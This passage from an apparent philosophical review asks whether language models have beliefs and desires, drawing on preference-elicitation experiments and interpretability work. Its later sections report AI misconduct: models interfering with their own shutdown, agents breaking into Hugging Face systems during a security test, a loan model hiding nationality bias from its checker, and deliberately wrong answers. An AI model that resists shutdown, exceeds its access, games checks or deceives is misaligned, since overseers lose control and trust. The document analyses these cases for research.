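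They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and some of them are lies. Almost anything a chatbot outputs might please somebody, so this second hypothesis explains little unless it also predicts what the chatbot would do when the truth was unwelcome to the user.

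Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They give no separate verdict on desire because they think a system can't have one without the other. Even so, their evidence bears more on belief. Othello-GPT has something like an internal representation of the board, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it wants to win. The closest evidence of an inner goal in their survey comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it writes verse, features for a rhyming word become active before it writes the line that ends with that word.

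*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an inner representation must meet to count as belief-like. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, this earlier paper found inconclusive evidence that language models have beliefs.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious. People will need some way to talk about what these systems will do in the meantime, so he introduces the term "belief*" for a state like belief that need not involve consciousness. A language model believes* that P if it roughly meets five conditions:

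1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently outputs P or something similar.
2. It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to other text it is producing.
3. It rarely outputs a denial of P, a claim not to know whether P, or a denial of something that plainly follows from P.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to output, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes this easier later.
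5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. He asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles were better than eggs, and it sometimes preferred one, sometimes the other, and sometimes neither. On 11 March he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, giving it the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. He thought it was probably wrong to say the models had beliefs* about such things. But they did much better with common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

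Both companies have released newer models since then, and Schwitzgebel remarked that things were changing fast. In 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein described coding agents that could hardly finish long tasks without fairly stable information about the code, but they still regarded sensitivity to prompts as a serious problem. The later evidence is therefore stronger for beliefs* that last for one task than for beliefs* that hold in every conversation.

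The conditions themselves also have a problem. Suppose a user tells a model to play a spy who must conceal that the microfilm is in the teapot. When a visitor asks where the microfilm is, the model outputs "I have no idea", but it keeps steering the visitor away from the teapot. The model fails the first and third conditions, although it seems to believe* that the microfilm is in the teapot. We could add "unless it aims to mislead", but this brings in something like a desire. The umbrella argument therefore applies to belief* too, so a definition of belief* needs a definition of desire*.

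### Desire with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel does not define desire*. The following conditions are an extension of his account, not his own proposal. A system desires* that P if it roughly meets these conditions:

1. When it believes* that its options differ only in whether they lead to P, it consistently takes one that does.
2. If one way of bringing about P fails, it tries others that it believes* would work, including some that nobody has suggested.
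3. It stops once it believes* that P is true, and starts again if it comes to believe* that P is no longer true.
4. When it passes up a chance to bring about P, this is because of something else it desires*, and it takes similar chances when there is no such conflict.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable if someone rewords its instructions or reorders its options in ways that have no bearing on P.

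The third condition gives desire* the direction of fit of a desire, and the fourth allows for conflicts like Marta's. The fourth would be too easy to satisfy if we could invent a rival desire* for every missed chance, so there must also be evidence of the rival in the agent's other choices.

ChatGPT 4.5 had no desire* for waffles over eggs, judging by Schwitzgebel's report. The party planner may have desired* a party, but to tell, we would need to know what it would have done if the café had closed. Coding agents that revise failed plans seem to meet the second condition, but it may still be unclear what they desire*. If an agent could make a program pass its tests by deleting the tests, its choice would help show whether it was aiming at a working program or only a good test result.

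A system that fully met these conditions might never feel disappointed or relieved. On the liberal account, it would then be a clear case of desire* but at best an in-between case of desire. By contrast, Wendy, the Weather Watcher who longs for snow, desires snow but can do nothing that would count as desiring* it.

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will drop the asterisk. Suppose a nurse's robot left some pills in a drawer yesterday, someone has secretly moved them, and the robot rolls to the drawer at pill time. People will naturally say that the robot thinks the pills are still there. After enough conversations like this, Schwitzgebel expects that "believe" will literally apply to such robots, and that asking whether they really believe anything will sound like "a philosopher's quibble". He expects people to still care about consciousness but to use other words for it. His reasoning applies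 equally to "want", though people may be slower to drop the asterisk there if they associate wanting more closely with feeling.

### Failures and origins

Many sceptics think we can explain what language models do without mentioning beliefs or desires. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments for this conclusion.

One argument is that if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes a few details, it may lack the ability it seemed to have. In the same way, a pupil who does well in her own teacher's arithmetic tests but can only guess in everyone else's has probably not learned arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter.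 People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many give a number without noticing that it was Noah's ark.

This reply suits a representationalist, who can say that the model has the ability but something interfered with it. A dispositionalist can say the same about the "strawberry" error, which is excusable because the model processes text in chunks rather than letters. But she can't excuse every failure this way, because on her account a belief consists in the dispositions that would have prevented the failures. Failing in many ordinary circumstances therefore amounts to lacking the belief, and isn't just evidence of lacking it.

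The other argument appeals to origins or mechanisms, for example that the model is only predicting the next word or only multiplying matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such an explanation rules out beliefs only if it competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs and is better. Often it doesn't compete, since predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logical task. Nor is it clearly better, since "it predicts the next word" is true of every output and so doesn't help us anticipate any particular one.

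Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the argument works better against reports of experience. Models learn from text full of people's descriptions of their feelings, so we would expect them to produce similar descriptions whether or not they felt anything. This doesn't matter to a narrow dispositionalist, who doesn't care where a system's dispositions came from, just as she doesn't care how Rudolfo learned tax law. But a liberal dispositionalist wants to know what the system feels, and she can't rely on its reports as she would on a person's.

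The authors end by defending "modest inflationism". They think people's willingness to attribute beliefs and desires to language models is some evidence that these words can apply to them, if we understand the words in an undemanding way. For example, Fodor's conditions may not capture everything about human belief, but a system that met them would have a real mental state, which the authors call an "F-belief". Like belief*, F-belief doesn't require consciousness, but it depends on inner representations rather than dispositions.

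### The actor and the part

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes three views of language models. The first is that they are mindless machines, and that it is a mistake to talk about their beliefs at all. The second is that they are mere role-players, and that we may talk about their beliefs as we talk about Hamlet's. The third, which he finds promising, is that they are minimal cognitive agents that may have beliefs and desires to some degree.

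The second framework develops a 2023 proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. They recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can use words like "wants" to predict its behaviour without taking them literally. They avoided claiming that nothing lies behind the character, so their view is weaker than the one Shevlin discusses. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan warns against the illusion that a chatbot is a thinking creature. He holds that a bare language model does not really believe anything, but that the word "believe" fits better when the model is part of a larger system with tools, cameras or a robot body.

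Role-play explains some strange behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending-machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. Nothing else about Claudius matched these claims, so a dispositionalist has no reason to treat them as evidence of what it believed either.

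Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires an actor. We can predict what Hamlet will do because a playwright and an actor with real minds are behind him. If nothing behind a chatbot has beliefs or desires, it is unclear why treating it as if it did works so well. One answer is that its training text came from people who had beliefs and desires. Shevlin thinks this answer works for older models, which drifted from one voice to another, but not for systems that keep a consistent character while they search the web, take in new information and cooperate with one another.

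This doesn't settle the matter, because training on human text might also produce a consistent and adaptable character. But a dispositionalist can explain the difference between acting and wanting by what the agent would do in other circumstances. An actor playing Macbeth raises a dagger over Duncan, but he would stop at once if the dagger turned out to be real. He also has plans of his own that are unrelated to the role. If a chatbot drops its villainous ambitions as soon as the user asks for a recipe, that is some reason to think it was only playing a villain. If a system pursued the same goal in every circumstance, even when this spoiled the performance, a narrow dispositionalist would have no grounds for saying it was only acting.

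### Who has the desire?

In the simulated town of Smallville, one language model, GPT-3.5, is used for the reasoning of every agent. One agent is organising a party and others have different goals, so the desire for a party can't simply belong to the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, and take the agent to be a larger program that includes its memory and goals.

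The same question arises for a chatbot that plays chess with one user and writes poetry for another. We can describe the trained model as disposed to play chess when asked for chess and to write poetry when asked for poetry, with the user's request as the stimulus. We can also treat the model and the conversation so far as a single object that is disposed to look for good chess moves, with the request as part of the disposition's basis. Both descriptions can be true, as long as we say which object we mean, as Handfield and Bird did with the uranium and the reactor.

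Some attitudes seem to belong to the model and others to a single conversation. A model's dispositions concerning the capital of France are much the same in every conversation, so we can attribute that belief* to the model. If a user mentions that she is allergic to nuts, only that conversation has the relevant dispositions, unless the system saves the fact for later. Grace Helton has argued that nobody believes something unless they can give it up in response to strong evidence. The numbers that make up a trained model do not change while people talk to it, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its outputs can change a great deal within one conversation. This supports attributing at least some beliefs to the conversation.

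It is harder to say whether a character has beliefs and desires of its own. If a conversation contains only one character, and the system acts on that character's goals throughout, we gain little by distinguishing the character from the system. If a user asks for a scene between a burglar and a detective, the two characters have opposed aims. It would be odd to say that the conversation wants the burglar both to escape and to be caught, and more natural to say that it is disposed to write a good scene. But if each character controlled its own tools and kept its own memory, they would be more like two residents of Smallville.

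### Machines and words

The verdicts are as follows:

| View | Belief | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) | Language agents have it | Language agents have it |
| Representations plus dispositions to act (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Open, though models represent the world | Open |
| Liberal dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | In-between at best without consciousness | In-between at best without consciousness |
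| Belief* and desire* | Yes for some common knowledge, no for much else (March 2025) | Depends on how the system adapts its means |
| Mere role-play | No, but a useful fiction | No, but a useful fiction |
| Minimal cognitive agents (Shevlin) | Perhaps, to a degree | Perhaps, to a degree |
| Modest inflationism (Grzankowski and colleagues) | Sometimes, in an undemanding sense | Sometimes, in an undemanding sense |

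*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) traces the disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. One way to identify such disputes is to imagine two people who agree about everything a system would do, how it works inside, and whether it feels anything. If they still disagree about whether it wants something, they disagree about the word "want".

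By this standard, we are asking about machines when we ask whether a chatbot's aims survive a change of wording, whether a coding agent would delete the tests, or whether any of these systems is conscious. Researchers can investigate the first two questions by experiment, but nobody has an agreed method for the third. Suppose everyone accepted that the party planner would find another room if the café closed, and that it felt nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would say that it wanted a party, and Schwitzgebel would say that it only partly did, but they would expect the same behavior from it, so their disagreement is largely about words. Whether a simple reinforcement learner has beliefs is also largely a question about words. So is whether to attribute a goal to a model or to a conversation, once we know when the goal persists.

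Shevlin recalls Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether computers can think is like asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing from this about how either moves. But Shevlin adds that people care whether "understands" or "wants" applies to a chatbot because they treat it differently if it does. Choosing a meaning for the word does not settle how they should treat it. For example, someone who thinks a life goes better when its desires are satisfied must still decide whether satisfying desires in the chosen sense would do any good.

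## What have tests of AI systems shown about their goals?

A system with a goal should keep pursuing it when someone rewords a question, and should change its methods when circumstances change. Researchers can easily ask a chatbot thousands of questions, so many experiments have tested whether its stated preferences are consistent. Others have tested whether those preferences affect its other behavior, with less impressive results.

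### Kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroids

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a national carbon tax and an asteroid strike. The researchers repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour one letter. They then looked for the utilities that best predicted the answers. They assumed that each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x), and that its utility varies around this average with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

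*P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )*

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the number in brackets. If a kayak's average utility is 1 higher than a horse's, and each has a variance of 0.5, the number in brackets is 1, and the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

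Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems that nobody deliberately gave them. Some of the values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many versions of Llama and Qwen, have all been superseded.

The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to others, using 20 small scenarios in which each starting point could lead to a good or a bad ending. The larger models' utilities for the starting points fitted the chances of reaching each ending fairly well. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This suggests that the models' rankings reflect how things usually happen. But a model could also rank hard work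 highly because people praise it in the text it learned from, and the test did not require the model to pursue anything.

### A neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the rankings depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and labels, and put the questions inside long software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed.

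Changing the permitted answers made much more difference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o compared the lives of people from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

Later models vary widely in this respect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a test in which 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked what they preferred. The share of these answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent across the models.

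GPT-4o's choices between countries followed a pattern, so they seem to reflect some leaning rather than indifference. A model with no leaning should choose at random or always pick the same letter. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

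A dispositionalist can accept both findings. GPT-4o was disposed to favour some countries when it had to choose, and to treat them all equally when it could. A person who felt more for people from one country but believed that all lives matter equally might be similar. To predict what either would do in a hospital with too few beds, we would need to know whether they could decline to choose, and a figure such as "ten American lives for one Japanese life" does not include that information.

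### More of a good thing

A utility function that fits one list of outcomes may fail for slightly different ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers a modest improvement in prison conditions to a new library, it should also prefer a large improvement to the library. More generally, if *p₁* is how often it chooses the worst version over a given alternative and *p₇* how often it chooses the best, then

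*p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇*

Across 16 combinations of models and settings, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the sequences met this condition. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so they could recognise which version was better.

Larger models did not do consistently better. Without time to reason before answering, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1 per cent. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score to 58.6 per cent and Mini's to 74.3 per cent. Scores were highest for outcomes about life and species, and lowest for religion and personal freedom, subjects on which the people who wrote the training text disagree.

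The test is strict, since a model fails a sequence if it chooses a better version even one time fewer, out of twenty, than a worse one. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also checked for a general upward trend, and found a statistically significant one in 77.2 per cent of sequences. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that always rejects all seven versions passes. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that a model responds to how good the outcomes are. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its choices changed relatively little from the worst version to the best. The results suggest that most models respond to improvements in roughly the right way, but with too many exceptions for one fixed ranking to explain all their choices.

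### Preferences that do not motivate

Ines shows that she wants a beer by getting up and going to the fridge. If she always ticked "beer" on questionnaires but never took a step to get one, we would doubt that she wanted one. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for something like those steps in seven AI models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini.

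Researchers first worked out each model's preferences from forced choices about countries, religions, animal species and policies. The resulting utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

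The judges preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But the models could do better when urged to make a special effort. The judges preferred those entries 76.8 per cent of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. Someone who wants a million pounds won't work harder because a stranger on a bus promises it to her. Unless the models took the promise seriously, the experiment doesn't show that their preferences failed to motivate them. There is some evidence that the models didn't simply ignore the promise. When the prize was something harmful, they wrote worse entries than when there was no sponsor, and these entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time. However, the models' makers had probably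 trained them to avoid such causes, and a mention of harm might make a model write worse whatever it believed about the prize.

Even so, the result is strong evidence against inferring desires directly from forced choices. The models' choices showed consistent preferences, and the models were able to work harder, but the prospect of getting what they preferred had no detectable effect on their effort.

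Models may also weigh things differently in questionnaires than in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models tested gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in questionnaires than in strategic games, and almost no weight to inequality in either. Observing a model in negotiations is therefore a better way to learn how it will negotiate than giving it a questionnaire.

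*Alignment Revisited* (2025) also looks for such gaps by comparing a model's answer to a general question with its choices in particular cases. In one case, the researchers described a medical treatment first by the number of people it would save and then by the number who would die. Someone whose only goal was to save lives should make the same choice either way.

These studies look for preferences that models have acquired without being told to. Goals that someone has just given a model are easier to study. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tested how fully models use their abilities to reach a given goal. They set tasks that involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan, and measured the abilities each task required with smaller tasks. For example, a model that can measure blocks accurately as a separate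 task, but takes too few measurements when told to build the tallest tower, isn't fully using its ability. Most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short in this way, and encouragement helped only moderately. Their shortfalls were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that a model's readiness to pursue a given goal is a fairly general disposition. Newer models have replaced the ones in this study too.

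### Talked out of arithmetic

To infer a goal from conduct, we also need to know what the agent believes, as the example of the imaginary sponsor shows. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models hold on to some very secure beliefs: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution happened, that the Earth is round, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

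The researchers tried to talk each model out of each belief in conversations of up to 20 turns, and repeated each conversation five times. They appealed to friendship, or argued that the model's convictions were only statistics from its training and so could not be knowledge, but they gave no evidence against the belief itself. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement.

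All eight models that researchers tested in October 2025 gave way. When a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 to be vulnerable and take a risk, it agreed that the Earth is flat. In February 2026, the researchers tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. These resisted appeals to friendship better, but they too eventually gave way when the researchers argued that the models couldn't really know anything.

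A model counted as giving way if it lapsed once in any of five long conversations, which is a low bar. Sokol and colleagues did not test people, and a student in a philosophy seminar might also concede that she can't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, yet still rely on arithmetic when she checks her change. Dispositionalists would want to know whether the models likewise went on acting as if the original claim were true. If a model agreed that the Earth was flat and then, in the same conversation, planned a flight using the usual routes and time zones, it would be better to say that it had humoured the user than that it had changed its mind. GPT-4o did go on to describe how day and night work on a flat Earth, but it might have been telling a story.

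Sometimes a prompt seems to change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. The effect was much weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They concluded that the first instruction had changed Gemini's belief about what it was. If so, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie. This complicates any experiment that needs to change what is at stake for a model without changing its beliefs.

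### Self-preservation or muddled instructions?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, reported that some models resisted being shut down. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they learned that their computer was about to shut down, and they sometimes interfered with the shutdown. In one version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even though it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the model wanted to keep running.

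Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but it couldn't always do both, and nobody had told it which mattered more. Perhaps it resisted only because the shutdown would have stopped it from finishing.

Both explanations fit what the model did, just as a woman who walks to the fridge may want to drink the beer or pour it away. But they make different predictions about other circumstances:

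| Change to the experiment | If the model wants to keep running | If it only wants to finish the problems |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions put the shutdown before the problems | It has the same reason to resist | It has no reason to resist |
| The model has already finished the problems | It has the same reason to resist | It has no reason to resist |
| The shutdown affects only another computer that holds the problems | It has no reason to resist | It has a reason to resist |

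Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the change in the top row. They told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. This is good evidence that confusion about priorities explained most of what Palisade had seen. It doesn't completely rule out a wish to keep running, because a strong disposition to follow clear instructions could mask a weak wish, as Marta's wish to sleep masks her liking for coffee. But the original experiment gives us no reason to think there was such a wish, since the unfinished problems can explain the resistance.

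Palisade tested more models and instructions in a later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to, in some cases in up to 97 per cent of runs. The models' behaviour depended on how clearly and strongly the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda would expect, but also on how far the wording suggested that their own survival was at stake.

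Unclear priorities do not explain that last finding. A wish to survive would explain it, but so would a tendency to play the role that the wording suggests, since many stories have machines that refuse to be switched off. The change in the middle row of the table would help test these explanations. If a model still resisted when it had no work left and the wording did not mention survival, neither unfinished work nor a role suggested by the wording could be the reason. The dispute therefore seems settled for the models and instructions that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, but open for some of the others.

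### What were the agents after?

In a more serious case in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published a report in August.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. It did not claim to have ruled out other motives.

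An agent that wanted the answers would normally take them and stop looking, while one that wanted to understand the scoring would normally keep studying the scoring program even after it had found the answers. But understanding how a test is scored is usually a means to something else, perhaps getting a high score or finding out what the task really is. METR's conclusion covers what the agents were looking for but leaves open why they wanted it.

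An agent's written reasoning is useful because it may mention a purpose that its actions leave unclear. Smith and colleagues think that when a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, we can usually conclude that it has that intention. They also warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action, and that future models might plan without writing anything down. So we should check the stated reasons against the rest of the agent's conduct, as with Ryle's man who took a humble government job.

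### Why animals are easier

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then runs out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining the same way, it has probably just learned a habit.

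The same question arises about a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. It might have been hiding its reasons from the program that checked the summaries, or it might just have acquired a habit of criticising certain people. One could test this by removing the checking program, making sure the model knew, and seeing whether it began to mention nationality. If it did, that would be evidence that it had been avoiding detection.

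With the dog, however, we start with a good idea of what it wants. Smith and colleagues point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain much of what animals do. If a badger digs under a fence towards some peanuts, we can assume it likes food and infer from its conduct where it thinks the food is. We don't know what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and a sentence in its instructions can change its beliefs. So we often have to infer both its beliefs and its desires at once, as with Bob and his umbrella, but with less background knowledge to help us.

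Language models also readily play roles, and unlike a dog, which may bluff, they can take the description of a scene as a request for fiction. In one test, a model's instructions describe it as an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it snapped to attention, then falsely told him they were safe. The description of its posture suggests that it was writing a scene. When the researchers told it to stop playing a role and describe itself, it almost always did.

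We often learn what people really believe by comparing their words with their actions. A man who says the ice is safe but won't step on it probably doesn't believe what he says. If a chatbot produces only text, we can only compare its words with other things it has said. Agents that write software or use other tools are better subjects, because what they do can conflict with what they say.

Even a text-only model can sometimes show two tendencies at once. In one experiment, a user asked Gemma 3, another Google model, to answer a biology question with a single letter, and said that the right answer would help him make a weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so on purpose. The explanation suggests that Gemma was disposed both to refuse and to obey the instruction about the format, and did some of each, though someone who saw only the letter might conclude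 that it was trying to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues note another possibility, that Gemma was trying to deceive the user and couldn't stop itself from revealing this. To find out, one could drop the demand for a single letter. If Gemma then simply refused, the wrong answers would look like a compromise.

### Looking inside

If conduct leaves a motive unclear, researchers can look inside the model and examine every number in it. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes like those used on Othello-GPT, and found that the internal activity of larger models predicted their choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They took this as evidence that the models represent how much they value things.

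But a model could represent a ranking without being motivated by it, just as a waiter may know which wines his customers prefer without sharing their tastes. Zhou and Ackerman's results show that models can have consistent rankings that don't affect how hard they work. They tested different models from the ones Mazeika and colleagues probed, but even a successful probe does not by itself show whether a ranking is a desire, because we also need to know what the ranking makes the model do.

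Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, often look for an inner state with the typical features of a belief or a desire. If they find one, they conclude that the model has that belief or desire. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this method is too fragile, partly because what researchers find depends on what they look for. For example, researchers studying Othello-GPT got very different results when they looked for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of "black" and "white". Other researchers trained a probe to recognise which statements a model took to be true, but it failed on sentences that contained "not".

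Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and base everything she says in court on that, without believing it. Her beliefs respond to evidence and persist outside court, while what she accepts depends on what she is trying to do. A state that represents the client as innocent might guide her speech in either case, so to find out which it is, we have to see what she does outside the courtroom or when more is at stake for her. They doubt that current probes could tell belief from acceptance in a language model, because the probes are trained to sort sentences into true and false and are not designed to detect such differences between situations.

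Friedman and Duede make a similar point about desire. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that language models have desires, using a list of eight features that desires typically have, such as a tendency to pay attention to whatever bears on what one wants. Researchers could look inside a model for signs of each feature. They could also offer the model choices and see which information it seeks out, and Friedman and Duede think such tests will be needed even if we can see everything inside the model.

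One could reply that this criticism applies only to today's probes. Researchers can run a probe while they vary the situation, and can alter a model's inner activity to see what changes, as they did with Othello-GPT. Friedman and Duede would welcome this, since they want to combine such tools with tests of behaviour. But varying the situation and watching the result is a test of behaviour, so the reply supports their main claim.

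A system may also contain no simple representation of a goal. Smith and colleagues imagine a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. A human opponent could notice the habit and prepare for it. But the program might contain nothing that represents this kind of attack, because each move comes from a separate search through possible positions. A representationalist might say that the program has no preference for these attacks. If the program also takes extra steps to set them up, a dispositionalist who looks only at conduct would say that the opponent has already found the preference.

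Evidence from inside a model is most useful when several processes could produce the same conduct and researchers already know what to look for. Suppose they had found one pattern of activity that appeared whenever a model's instructions conflicted, and another that appeared whenever a story threatened a character with death. They could check which was present when the model resisted a shutdown, then suppress each in turn and see whether the resistance stopped. This might distinguish confusion from something like a wish to survive, even if the model resisted in every version of the experiment. But they would have learned what each pattern meant from when it appeared and what the model did as a result.
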